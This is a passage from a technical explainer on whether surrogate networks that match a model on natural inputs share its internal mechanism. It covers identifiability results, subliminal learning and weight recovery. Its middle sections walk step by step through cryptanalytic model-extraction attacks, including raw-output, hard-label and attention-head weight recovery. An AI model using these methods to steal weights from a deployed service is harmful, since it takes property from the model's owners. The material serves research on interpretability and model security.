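The inputs in the first two rows must not all lie on one line. A million inputs from the unit square leave four of the seven quantities undetermined. Seven well-chosen inputs from the square of side 2 can determine all seven, because that square contains points of each kind. But a network with very different weights might still fit those seven points, since local identifiability covers only small changes to the weights.

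### Smooth activations

Hat functions work because a ReLU network can be exactly zero over a long stretch and then start to rise. An analytic function cannot be constant on an interval unless it is constant everywhere, because it equals a power series around each point, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh are analytic, and so is any network whose activation functions are all analytic.

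Sarangi and colleagues prove that for a family of analytic networks with q parameters, almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough. If two networks in the family give the same outputs on those inputs, they give the same outputs everywhere. Similarly, n + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree n. The two-neuron layout has nine parameters, so 19 inputs would be enough if we replaced ReLU with the sigmoid. For networks of this type, the team also constructed sets of 2q − 2 inputs that fail, so the number cannot be much lower in general. Fewer inputs suffice for some networks if one can also observe the hidden layers. The theorem also covers transformers if their activation functions are analytic.

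This theorem is about functions and does not address the weights. For tanh networks, Phuong and Lampert cite a 1994 result by Fefferman and Markel that the function determines both the layout and the weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs.

Even for smooth networks, testing on natural inputs may not establish everywhere agreement. "Almost any" excludes sets of inputs with zero volume, and natural inputs may all come from such a set. For example, if the border pixels are always black, two sigmoid networks that differ only in their weights on those pixels agree on every natural image.

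The theorem also needs exact equality, and a smooth neuron can be very nearly silent on natural data. Suppose that natural inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and that the original model has a neuron

sigmoid(20·(x − 2))

which the surrogate lacks. If the neuron's outgoing weight is 1 and everything else is the same, the models differ by exactly this neuron's output.

| x | Output of the neuron |
|---|---|
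| 0 | about 4·10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | about 2·10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | nearly 1 |

On natural inputs, the difference is at most about 2·10⁻⁹. In exact arithmetic it is never zero, so a single input would be enough to detect it. But many networks use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so adding 2·10⁻⁹ to an output of 1 gives 1. Even with more digits, we could not distinguish this neuron's effect from the ordinary error of a fitted surrogate. A steeper neuron is even harder to detect. If we replace the 20 with 200, the output at x = 1 falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, while at x = 3 it remains nearly 1.

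Two smooth networks therefore cannot agree exactly on an interval and disagree outside it, but they can agree on the interval to any number of digits and still disagree outside it. When judging a surrogate, such near-exact agreement is just as bad as exact agreement that fails outside the interval.

### When a small average error is enough

There are networks for which a small average error on one distribution does imply a small error everywhere. Xu, Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification*, prove this for ReLU networks of the form

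f(x) = ReLU(w1·x) + … + ReLU(wk·x)

The original model and the surrogate each have one hidden layer of k neurons, with no biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weight vectors of length 1. In the original model, no two of these vectors are close to each other or to each other's negatives. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and "everywhere" means everywhere on that sphere.

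Let η be the average absolute difference between the two networks. If η is at most 1/(6126·d²·k²), then the difference at every point of the sphere is at most

20·k²·√(d³·η)

The proof again relies on kinks. Suppose one of the original network's neurons has no close match in the surrogate. Xu and colleagues look at a thin band of the sphere around that neuron's critical hyperplane. Over most of the band, all the other neurons in both networks stay either on or off, so their combined contribution is linear. A linear function cannot cancel the neuron's kink at the hyperplane, so on a line that crosses the hyperplane and extends a distance t to either side, the total error is at least t²/4. Therefore, if the average error is very small, each of the original's neurons must have a close match in the surrogate, and the two networks' outputs are then close across the whole sphere.

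Without biases, every critical hyperplane passes through the center of the sphere and cuts it in half, so uniform inputs fall on both sides equally often. Natural data need not be split evenly. The guarantee also requires a very small average error. With ten inputs and five neurons, we would need an average error of about 4·10⁻¹¹ to guarantee that the error is at most 0.1 everywhere.

The paper's main result, for networks that square each neuron's sum instead of applying a ReLU, needs much weaker assumptions about the inputs. Such a network computes a quadratic function, and squaring doesn't switch a neuron off across a whole region of inputs, as a ReLU can. The inputs only need to be bounded and vary enough in every direction. Small average error then implies small error on every input up to the same size limit, even though many different sets of weights give the same function.

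For ReLU networks, a single bias can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an extra neuron, 100·ReLU(w·x − 0.99), where w is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions. The neuron outputs zero on all but about three billionths of the unit sphere, so the networks differ by only about 5·10⁻¹⁰ on average over the sphere, even though they differ by 1 at x = w.

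## Why extraction attacks query far from the data

In an extraction attack, the attacker chooses the inputs and so is not limited to natural ones. To extract a ReLU network, the attacker searches for critical points, where a neuron switches and the slope of the output changes. If a neuron has no critical points among natural inputs, the attacker has to search outside them.

### Recovering the example network from its answers

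Suppose an attacker can ask for f(x1, x2) at any point but cannot see the weights of the two-neuron network. The attacker might begin with the line x2 = 0, where the network reduces to

f(x1, 0) = 2·ReLU(x1 + 3) − ReLU(3·x1 − 6)

The slope along this line is 0 up to x1 = −3, then 2 up to x1 = 2, and −1 after that. Two nearby queries give the slope at a point. For example, f(0, 0) = 6 and f(0.1, 0) = 6.2, so the slope at x1 = 0 is 2. At x1 = 5 the output is 7 and the slope is −1. The slopes differ, so there must be a critical point between x1 = 0 and x1 = 5.

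The attacker could find the critical point by repeatedly halving the segment, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* gives a faster method. If the segment contains only one critical point, the output follows one straight line before it and another after it. Here the lines are 6 + 2·x1 and 12 − x1, which meet at x1 = 2, where both equal 10. One more query confirms that f(2, 0) is 10. On a longer segment, from −5 to 5, the lines are 0 and 12 − x1, which meet outside the segment, at x1 = 12. The segment must therefore contain more than one critical point, so the attacker splits it and finds the one at x1 = −3 in the left half.

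The search has now found one point on each critical line. To find the angle of the line through (2, 0), the attacker measures the gradient on both sides of that point.

| Side of (2, 0) | Queries | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Left | f(1.8, 0) = 9.6, f(1.9, 0) = 9.8, f(1.9, 0.1) = 9.4 | (2, −4) |
| Right | f(2.1, 0) = 9.9, f(2.2, 0) = 9.8, f(2.1, 0.1) = 9.4 | (−1, −5) |

The gradient changes by (−3, −1). Only one neuron has switched, so the contributions of all the others cancel in the difference, and this neuron's incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Its sum is zero at (2, 0), so with weights of 3 and 1 the bias is −6, since 3·2 + 1·0 − 6 = 0. At (−3, 0) the gradient goes from (0, 0) to (2, −4), which gives weights in the ratio 1 to −2 and, with weights of 1 and −2, a bias of 3.

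Both points lie outside the unit square. The gradient is (2, −4) everywhere inside the square, so no number of queries there could reveal either neuron.

### Finding the side on which a neuron is on

The change in gradient doesn't determine the overall sign of a neuron's weights, because flipping the signs of its weights and bias only adds a linear function to the output. At this stage, the second neuron's sum could be either 3·x1 + x2 − 6 or −3·x1 − x2 + 6.

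To decide which sign is right, the attacker can step away from (2, 0) in the direction (2, 1), which leaves x1 − 2·x2, and so the other neuron's sum, unchanged. One step back gives f(0, −1) = 10, the same as at (2, 0), while one step forward gives f(4, 1) = 3. The neuron is off where the output doesn't change, so it is on at (4, 1). The first sign is right because 3·x1 + x2 − 6 equals 7 there, which is positive.

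In general, this method needs a direction that changes one neuron's sum and no other in its layer. Such a direction may not exist if the layer has more neurons than inputs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction* notes that almost all interesting networks have a layer like this. For such layers, the 2020 attack tried every combination of the neurons' signs, which takes few extra queries but a lot of computation. The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from 256 for eight neurons to more than 10^38 for 128.

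### What deeper networks add

In a deeper network, a search along a line finds critical points from all layers, so the attack first has to pick out those of the first layer. A first-layer neuron has a flat critical hyperplane, so any two of its critical points give the same weights, up to scale. A deeper neuron's hyperplane bends, so two of its points usually give different results. The attack therefore keeps the weights that turn up repeatedly. Once it has the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer.

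But the attacker cannot set these new inputs freely. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and on average about half the neurons are off at any given input. When a neuron is off, it outputs zero, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights that multiply its output.

The small network from Liu and colleagues shows how an attack gets around this. Its deeper neuron has weights 2, −4 and −1 on the three first-layer neurons. The first two are on at one of the deeper neuron's critical points, (4, 0), and the attacker can use the gradients there to find the ratio 2 to −4. The first and third are on at another critical point, (−10/3, 4), where the gradients give the ratio 2 to −1. Both ratios include the first neuron's weight, so the attacker can combine them into 2, −4, −1. A single critical point with all three neurons on would not be enough, because a network with two inputs has only two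 slopes to measure and there would be three unknown weights.

This shortage gets worse with depth, because if only a few neurons are on in an early layer, every later layer receives only a few independent quantities. In the fourth layer of a classifier of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found that the older method could use only about 6% of critical points to determine a neuron's weights. They instead take the whole set of weights that each critical point allows and look for what pairs of these sets have in common, which makes at least 90% of the points usable.

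Extraction attacks that query far from the data can still miss some weights. All of a neuron's critical points may lie where some earlier neuron is off, even though the two neurons are on together elsewhere. The weight between them then affects the output but can't be detected at any of the later neuron's critical points.

Rounding errors also build up from layer to layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction*, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. The attack corrects this by using the rough weights to predict new critical points, locating those points precisely with further queries, and solving for the weights again. These steps require 64-bit outputs for inputs that differ by tiny amounts. Natural data are also unsuitable here because a photo collection will hardly ever contain two copies of a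 picture that differ by a millionth in one pixel.

### Where the queries go

*Cryptanalytic Extraction* assumes that the attacker can feed the network any list of numbers, whether or not it resembles an image. Rolnick and Körding use long line segments, each tangent at its midpoint to a large sphere around the origin. Length helps because a long enough random line will cross any given flat hyperplane with probability one. They avoid the area near the origin because critical hyperplanes lie closer together there and are easy to confuse, so their choice is not evidence that neurons rarely switch near ordinary inputs.

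Liu and colleagues search a box in which every input runs from −1,000 to 1,000. They made it this large so that most neurons would switch somewhere inside it. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, all possible 784-pixel images fill about 10⁻²⁵⁸⁸ of the box's volume. A random query from the box has pixel values in the hundreds, half of them negative.

Searching such a large area makes the attack likely to find every neuron, but it goes much farther than is mathematically necessary. In the two-neuron example, the first critical line passes within 0.45 of the unit square and the second within 0.63. Queries on both sides of these lines would be enough, and they could all lie within 1 of the square.

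### What attacks have recovered

The largest network in the 2020 paper had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 weights. In less than an hour, using about 3 million queries (roughly 30 per weight), the attack produced a copy whose output differed from the original's by at most 2^−24.7, or about 4 × 10^−8, anywhere in the large ball used as the test region. The deepest network in the paper had three hidden layers, and for years attacks did not succeed on deeper networks in practice.

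Liu and colleagues extracted networks with up to eight hidden layers, though with only eight neurons in each. They also replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a method whose running time grows much more slowly as layers get wider. In the digit classifier they recovered 99.7% of the effective weights, those that can affect the output somewhere in the box. The overall figure is so high because about 93% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In later hidden layers the share was as low as 85%.

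A few missing weights can affect a large part of the input space, so the team also measured "coverage", the proportion of random points in the box where no missing weight has any influence. Coverage was 75% for the digit classifier, and the copy's relative error was below 0.003% on about that share of the box. One missing weight affected 11% of the box. When the team doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

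All these attacks use the network's raw output, but many services return only a label, such as "shoe", which hides the slope. An attacker can still look for the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a critical hyperplane.

Suppose the two-neuron network outputs "yes" when f is above 3 and "no" otherwise. Near (1.5, 1.5), the decision boundary follows the line 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 3 = 0 while the second neuron is off. At (1.5, 1.5) the second neuron switches on, and the boundary bends to follow x1 + 5·x2 = 9. This bend gives the attacker one point on the second neuron's critical line. The attacker has to collect many bends and work out which belong to the same neuron.

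Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this for classifiers of digits and clothing with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They find the signs from the decision boundary, because a neuron's weights affect the boundary's direction only where the neuron is on. In the example, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (2, −4) on the off side, which comes from the first neuron alone, and (2, −4) − (3, 1) = (−1, −5) on the on side. Comparing these directions over many bends usually shows which side is the on side, with no further queries. In a test on a wider network, they supplied the earlier layers' weights and the attacked layer's weights except for each neuron's sign, and the method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

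| Attack | Hidden layers | Answers | Queries | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction* | 1 of 128 neurons | raw output | 3 million | all weights, very precisely |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 neurons | raw output | 300 million | 99.7% of effective weights, 75% coverage |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 of 16 neurons | labels | 5 billion | all neurons except dead and almost-dead ones |
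| Ito and colleagues | 6 of 16 neurons | labels | 106 billion | all neurons except dead and almost-dead ones |

The networks in the table are tiny by current standards, and in every case the attacker knew the number of layers and their sizes. Rolnick and Körding didn't need this information. They counted the hyperplanes to get the size of the first layer, and used the bends in the other boundaries to assign the remaining neurons to layers. In their experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of networks with two.

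"Recovered" needs some care in the last two rows. Ito and colleagues call a neuron dead if it is never on, and almost dead if it is on for at most 1% of random-noise inputs, with each pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution. On 100,000 such inputs, the copies and the originals gave the same label between 98.5% and 100% of the time.

A neuron that almost never activates on noise can still matter for pictures. For example, a neuron might add up a patch of 100 pixels and subtract 30. On noise, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so it exceeds 30 only about once in 740 inputs. In a picture with a white patch there, the sum is 100 and the neuron is strongly active. A copy without this neuron could agree almost perfectly with the original on noise and be wrong on every such picture.

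### Attention layers

The attention layers of a language model contain no ReLUs, so they have no critical points to search for. But an attacker who can query a single attention head on its own can easily recover that head's weights from unusually short inputs.

An attention head takes a sequence of vectors, the last of which is y. It gives each vector x in the sequence a score, y·(W x), where W is a matrix of weights. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose for simplicity that the output is a single number, the average of v·x over the sequence, weighted by these shares, where v is a vector of weights.

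If the sequence is a single vector x, its share is 1 whatever W is, so the output is v·x. With d-dimensional vectors, d such queries are enough to determine v.

With two vectors, x and y, the output is

p·(v·x) + (1 − p)·(v·y)

where p is the share of x. Since v is now known, we can solve for p. If v·x is 4, v·y is 0 and the output is 3, then p must be 3/4. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals the difference between the two scores, here ln 3, or about 1.1. Each pair of vectors therefore gives one linear equation for the entries of W, and d² suitable pairs determine all of them. For vectors with 64 entries, this comes to 4,160 queries in total.

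In real attention heads, W is the product of two smaller matrices. The output depends only on that product, so no query can recover the two matrices individually. A complete language model is also much harder to extract than a single head, because it stacks many heads and MLPs and normally accepts only tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

In natural text, a head usually attends to hundreds of vectors at once, and its output mixes all their scores. The short inputs are useful because they remove this mixing. Their distance from the data doesn't help, and very large vectors would make the difference between the scores impossible to recover, because p would round to 0 or 1.

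### How near critical hyperplanes lie to natural data

For a first-layer neuron with incoming weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the critical hyperplane is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Rolnick and Körding draw the initial weights with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, and the biases with a variance of 1. The length of w is then close to 1.41, so before training, half of all first-layer critical hyperplanes pass within about 0.5 of the origin. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the origin is an all-black image, and an image with a single white pixel is at a distance of 1 from it. Many of the hyperplanes therefore start close to the data, although training moves them.

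Some of a trained network's critical hyperplanes must pass between natural inputs. If no neuron switched on or off between these inputs, the network would be a single linear function on all of them and could do no better than a linear model. *REALM* found that a trained network's on/off pattern may be nearly unique to each input, which suggests that many neurons switch. Whenever a neuron is on for one picture and off for another, its critical hyperplane crosses the straight line between the two. The crossing point may still be an unnatural input. For example, the midpoint between a picture of a shoe and a picture of a shirt shows a faint shoe on top of a faint shirt.

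Some neurons, at the other extreme, hardly ever switch. In the digit classifier that Liu and colleagues attacked, seven of the 64 hidden neurons have no critical points even in the box from −1,000 to 1,000, so each is always on or always off there. In the four networks that Ito and colleagues extracted, only four of 320 hidden neurons were dead or almost dead on noise, and they found none that were always on.

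Boxes and noise are poor substitutes for natural images, so we can't infer from these counts how many neurons switch between on and off on real data. Anyone who has a network's weights can measure this by running natural inputs through it and recording which neurons are on for some inputs and off for others. The remaining neurons never switch on those inputs, like the two neurons of the example network on the unit square, and an attack restricted to natural inputs could not find their critical hyperplanes.

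### Learning from given inputs instead of chosen ones

An attacker who has only natural inputs can train a copy on the network's outputs, as Jagielski and colleagues did with the clothing classifier. They doubt that training can ever produce a functionally equivalent copy. One of their reasons is a theorem that the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth. The theorem applies to learning methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including the usual training by gradient descent. Trained networks don't have random weights, so they may be easier to learn.

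Choosing the inputs seems to help even when the copy only has to be right on average over a fixed distribution. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer to a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs. Its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the input dimension, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and the desired accuracy. At the time, nobody had found such an algorithm that learns from random examples from the same distribution, and several partial results suggest that none exists.

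To find critical points, Chen and colleagues' algorithm divides a random line into equal intervals and compares the gradients at all the midpoints. Searching by repeated halving can miss a narrow bump, which, like the spikes that rule out identification from a finite sample, has a slope of zero on both sides. If the ends and midpoint of a segment all lie outside the bump, the three slopes are equal and the search stops without finding it. Bumps too narrow for the algorithm's grid can arise only from groups of nearly identical neurons that almost cancel. A much smaller network can replace such a group with little average error, so the copy may lack some of the original's neurons and still meet the guarantee.

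## What natural inputs leave undetermined

A surrogate can match the original model on every natural input and still work differently inside, for four separate reasons. Some neurons may never switch between on and off across the data, the data may never vary in some directions, two features may always occur together, and some differences may be too small for the comparison to detect.

### Neurons that never switch

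A neuron that is off for every natural input, like the second neuron of the example network on the unit square, can have any weights that keep it off for those inputs. A surrogate can also have extra neurons. Jagielski and colleagues point out that adding a neuron doesn't change a network's function if the neuron never contributes to the output. If the networks only have to agree on natural inputs, the extra neuron can contribute any amount on other inputs.

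Neurons that are always on leave a less obvious freedom. Only the total of their contributions affects the output, and we can divide that total among neurons in many ways. On the unit square, the two-neuron network's output is 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6, and all of it comes from one neuron that combines both inputs. The network

ReLU(2·x1 + 1) + ReLU(5 − 4·x2)

gives exactly the same output on the square, but it has two neurons that each read a single input. Someone who studied this surrogate would conclude that the original model processes x1 and x2 separately and only adds up the results at the end.

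### Data on a diagonal

Now suppose natural inputs lie only on the diagonal of the square, where x1 = x2 = t and t runs from 0 to 1. The first neuron's sum is 3 − t, which is always positive, and the second neuron's is 4t − 6, which is always negative. The output is therefore 2·(3 − t), or 6 − 2t. At least three simple surrogates match this output exactly.

| Model | Output on the diagonal | Output at (1, 0) | Effect of raising x1 by 1 |
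|---|---|---|---|
| 6 − 2·x1 | 6 − 2t | 4 | −2 |
| 6 − 2·x2 | 6 − 2t | 6 | 0 |
| 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6 | 6 − 2t | 8 | +2 |
| Original model (near the diagonal) | 6 − 2t | 8 | +2 |

No test on the diagonal can distinguish these surrogates, because the data never vary in the direction (1, −1), in which one input rises while the other falls. Adding any multiple of x1 − x2 to a surrogate leaves its output on the diagonal unchanged, but adding 100·(x1 − x2), for example, changes its output at (1, 0) by 100.

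The last column matters most to anyone who reads the surrogate as an explanation. Raising x1 alone raises the output of the original model, lowers the output of 6 − 2·x1, and leaves the output of 6 − 2·x2 unchanged.

### Features that always occur together

We can also describe x1 and x2 on the diagonal as two features that always have the same value, so that a surrogate can use either one. But features can coincide even when the data vary in every direction. Suppose that natural inputs fill two small squares. In one of them, x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 0.4, and in the other they are both between 0.6 and 1. The function

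s(z) = ReLU(5z − 2) − ReLU(5z − 3)

is 0 when z is at most 0.4 and 1 when z is at least 0.6. A network that outputs s(x1) and a network that outputs s(x2) therefore agree exactly on both squares. In each network, one neuron is off throughout the lower square and on in the upper one, so we can't blame neurons that never switch. At (1, 0), one network gives 1 and the other gives 0.

Something similar can happen with photographs. If every picture of a boat in a collection also shows water, a classifier that detects hulls and one that detects water may give the same labels. This is probably the most serious of the four problems for interpretability, because a person would describe the two classifiers as doing different things, whereas a wrong weight on a pixel that is always black doesn't affect any prediction on natural inputs.

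### Differences too small to count

Real data rarely lie exactly on a line. Suppose x1 and x2 can differ by up to 0.01. The surrogate 6 − 2·x1 differs from the original model by 4·(x1 − x2), which is then at most 0.04. It passes on every natural input with a tolerance of 0.05, but it is still off by 4 at (1, 0). When we allow a tolerance, natural inputs leave the model's behavior along a direction undetermined even if they vary slightly in that direction.

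Images vary only a little in most directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 values each, 98 directions are enough. The other directions may still matter to a classifier, since small variations can carry information, but getting them wrong may add very little to a surrogate's average error.

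### Why gradient descent does not settle the matter

Plain gradient descent does not select the right surrogate out of all those that fit, and the form of its updates explains why.

Let w be the incoming weights of a first-layer neuron and b its bias. For an input x, these weights affect the output only through the sum w·x + b. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to w is then some number c(x) times x itself. Gradient descent adds up these derivatives over the training inputs and takes a small step of size η against the total:

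w_new = w_old − η · Σ c(x)·x

Each update to the weights w is a linear combination of training inputs. If a direction v is orthogonal to all of these inputs, no update changes v·w, so this component of the weights keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

If we fit a linear surrogate a·x1 + b·x2 + c on the diagonal, where every training input has the form (t, t), each update changes a and b by the same amount. Training brings a + b to −2 and c to 6, but a − b keeps its initial value.

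| Starting values of a and b | a − b | Surrogate after training | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −2 | 6 − 2·x1 | 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 − x1 − x2 | 5 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 6 − 2·x2 | 6 |
| 3 and −3 | 6 | 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6 | 8 |

All four surrogates have zero error on the data, but training reaches the one that is also correct at (1, 0) only if it happens to begin from a suitable starting point.

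The argument applies to the first layer of a network of any depth. It also applies to a neuron that is off for every training input, because c(x) is then always zero and none of the neuron's incoming weights change. In later layers, the previous layer's outputs take the place of the inputs. Those outputs change during training, so the weights in a direction stay fixed only if that direction is unused throughout training.

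These leftover weights can have large effects. Melamed and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, where the data leave ℓ directions unused and gradient descent trains only the first layer. They proved that at any input on which k neurons are on, the slope of the output in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d))

For images of 784 pixels, of which 100 along the border are always black, the slope is at least 0.18 with a probability of more than 99% if half the neurons are on. The analysis also shows that if there are far more unused directions than neurons, a fairly small change to the input, entirely in those directions, can flip the network's label.

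The argument fails for some common training methods, such as weight decay. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so after T steps the leftover part shrinks to (1 − ηλ)^T of its original size, where λ is the decay strength. If η and λ are both 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight by the size of its recent derivatives, so the update is generally no longer a combination of training inputs. For example, if the data lie on the line x2 = 2·x1, plain gradient descent changes the second weight by twice as much as the first, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the data lie on the diagonal x2 = x1, the two weights have equal derivatives, so Adam keeps the difference between them fixed, as gradient descent does. The weights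 on an always-black pixel have derivatives of zero, so Adam doesn't change them either.

Neither method gives the surrogate any information about the original model in the unused directions. With weak decay and enough training, the linear surrogate ends up close to 6 − x1 − x2 from any initialization. The outcome is predictable, but the surrogate gives about 5 at (1, 0), where the original model gives 8.

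### Students trained on noise

If starting weights determine what the training data leave undetermined, then two networks with the same starting weights should resemble each other in ways that the data alone do not explain. Cloud and colleagues found a case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They trained a student network to match a teacher network's outputs using only noise as input, and the student learned to recognize digits.

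Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Teacher and student began with identical weights. Each had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and 13 outputs, of which ten stood for the digits and three had no meaning. They trained the teacher on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. Then they trained the student to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The student never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs, yet on average it classified 55% of the test digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50%.)

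A short calculation shows why a common start helps. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights by a small amount Δ. This changed the three meaningless outputs on the noise images by about J·Δ, where J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, so a student that still has the starting weights is off by that amount. The student's first step to reduce the squared error is proportional to Jᵀ·J·Δ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to the squared length of J·Δ, which can't be negative, so the step takes the student toward the teacher's weights or sideways.

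This covers only one small step. Over full training runs, Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates aligned only very slightly with a direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine between the two was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In a second set of runs, they removed this slight overlap from every update, and digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the error on the three outputs followed almost the same course as before. The students in both sets therefore matched their teachers about equally well on everything they were trained to match, but only those in the first set could read digits.

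*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with one hidden layer and more controls. Students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75%, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%, no better than chance. The paper concluded that shared starting weights are necessary.

That conclusion seems too strong. As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Through Noise*, the student's weights from the last hidden layer to the ten digit outputs receive no training. If these weights start out different from the teacher's, the student will fail to identify digits even if its hidden layers have become just like the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues randomized one part of the student at a time. With new random weights in both hidden layers, the student learned less efficiently but could still recognize digits if it had enough meaningless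 outputs to match. With new random weights into the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance in every case. A convolutional student, whose layout differs from the teacher's, still learned somewhat as long as the two shared their output weights.

So the noise images constrained the hidden layers more than the failed control suggests, and sharing starting weights mattered mostly at the outputs. A surrogate such as a transcoder or a decision tree normally shares no starting weights with the original model, so it lacks this benefit.

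Li and colleagues also found that noise works better than real digits as training input for the student. Their explanation is that digit images excite only a narrow range of the directions in which the network can respond, while noise excites nearly all of them. But images of a single constant value and images with shuffled pixels, which are also unnatural, did worse than real digits. Brockers and colleagues had to use smooth noise for convolutional students because independent random pixels did not reliably activate the network's features.

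### Shared starts in language models

In the usual experiment with language models, a teacher trained to favor some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to favor the same animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much this depends on what the two models have in common. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. For each student, they measured the rise in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

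| Teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference can pass between models with different starting weights, but in Pythia the effect is far weaker than between models that share them. The medians leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls, so they understate the gap. In OLMo, another family of models, the median rise was 9.6 points within the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when the starting weights, the training text or both differed. Sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage in OLMo.

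Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of the text it generated. In these runs, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Perhaps the starting weights matter less when the training signal is richer, but the teachers in these runs had also acquired their preference in a different way.

Besides starting weights, the order in which networks learn things can make them differ inside, even when they behave the same on training and test data. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy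 fact accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the hard fact first narrowed this gap.

### Recovering a teacher's weights from its students

Natural data can nevertheless determine a great deal about a network. To match it closely, a surrogate has to reproduce the kink of every neuron that switches among the training images. A digit classifier with 64 hidden neurons also has only about 51,000 parameters, while its ten raw outputs on 60,000 training images give 600,000 constraints. Having more constraints than parameters does not by itself guarantee that the data determine the network, as the unit square showed, but real images are much more varied than points from one linear region.

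Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, used ordinary images to recover the weights of trained classifiers. A student the same size as the teacher usually gets stuck during training before it matches well. In one test, the teacher had four hidden neurons and none of 20 such students reached zero error. The team therefore trained several wider students, typically by a factor of four, to reproduce the teacher's raw outputs. Some of these students' neurons copy the teacher's, while the spare ones duplicate or cancel one another or have critical hyperplanes outside the data. The copies recur across students and the spare neurons mostly don't, so the method groups similar neurons across all the students, keeps the large groups, merges each into a single neuron and fine-tunes the resulting network.

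For a digit classifier with 64 ReLU neurons, the reconstructed network had 12% more neurons than the teacher. The average cosine distance between the incoming weights of the teacher's neurons and those of their recovered counterparts was equivalent to an angle of about 1.7 degrees. This is a very close match, since two random directions in 784 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. The match also suggests that few of the 64 neurons were always on or always off for these images. The method worked about as well on a digit classifier when the students saw only pictures of clothing. A ReLU classifier of color photographs was harder to reconstruct, with an angle of about 4 degrees and nearly twice as many neurons in the reconstruction as in the teacher.

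The angle depends mostly on a neuron's large weights, so it can be small even when the small weights are wrong, such as those on pixels that hardly vary. The method also requires the teacher's raw scores or probabilities, not just its labels, and it takes a lot of computation because the students must reach a very low error. The largest teachers trained on images had either one hidden layer of 256 neurons or three hidden layers of 30 each. Martinelli and colleagues leave open which inputs, and how many, are enough to identify a network.

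Each wide student matched its teacher closely on natural images but also contained neurons with no counterpart in the teacher. Identifying those neurons required comparing several students, so someone with only one surrogate may not be able to tell which of its neurons correspond to the teacher's.

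## Surrogates that match outputs by a different mechanism

When several surrogates fit the data equally well, random starting weights can determine which one training reaches. The training objective can also bias the choice in a consistent direction. Transcoder training rewards sparsity as well as accuracy, so among accurate surrogates it favors the one with the fewest active features, even if the original model works differently.

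### What the training objective rewards

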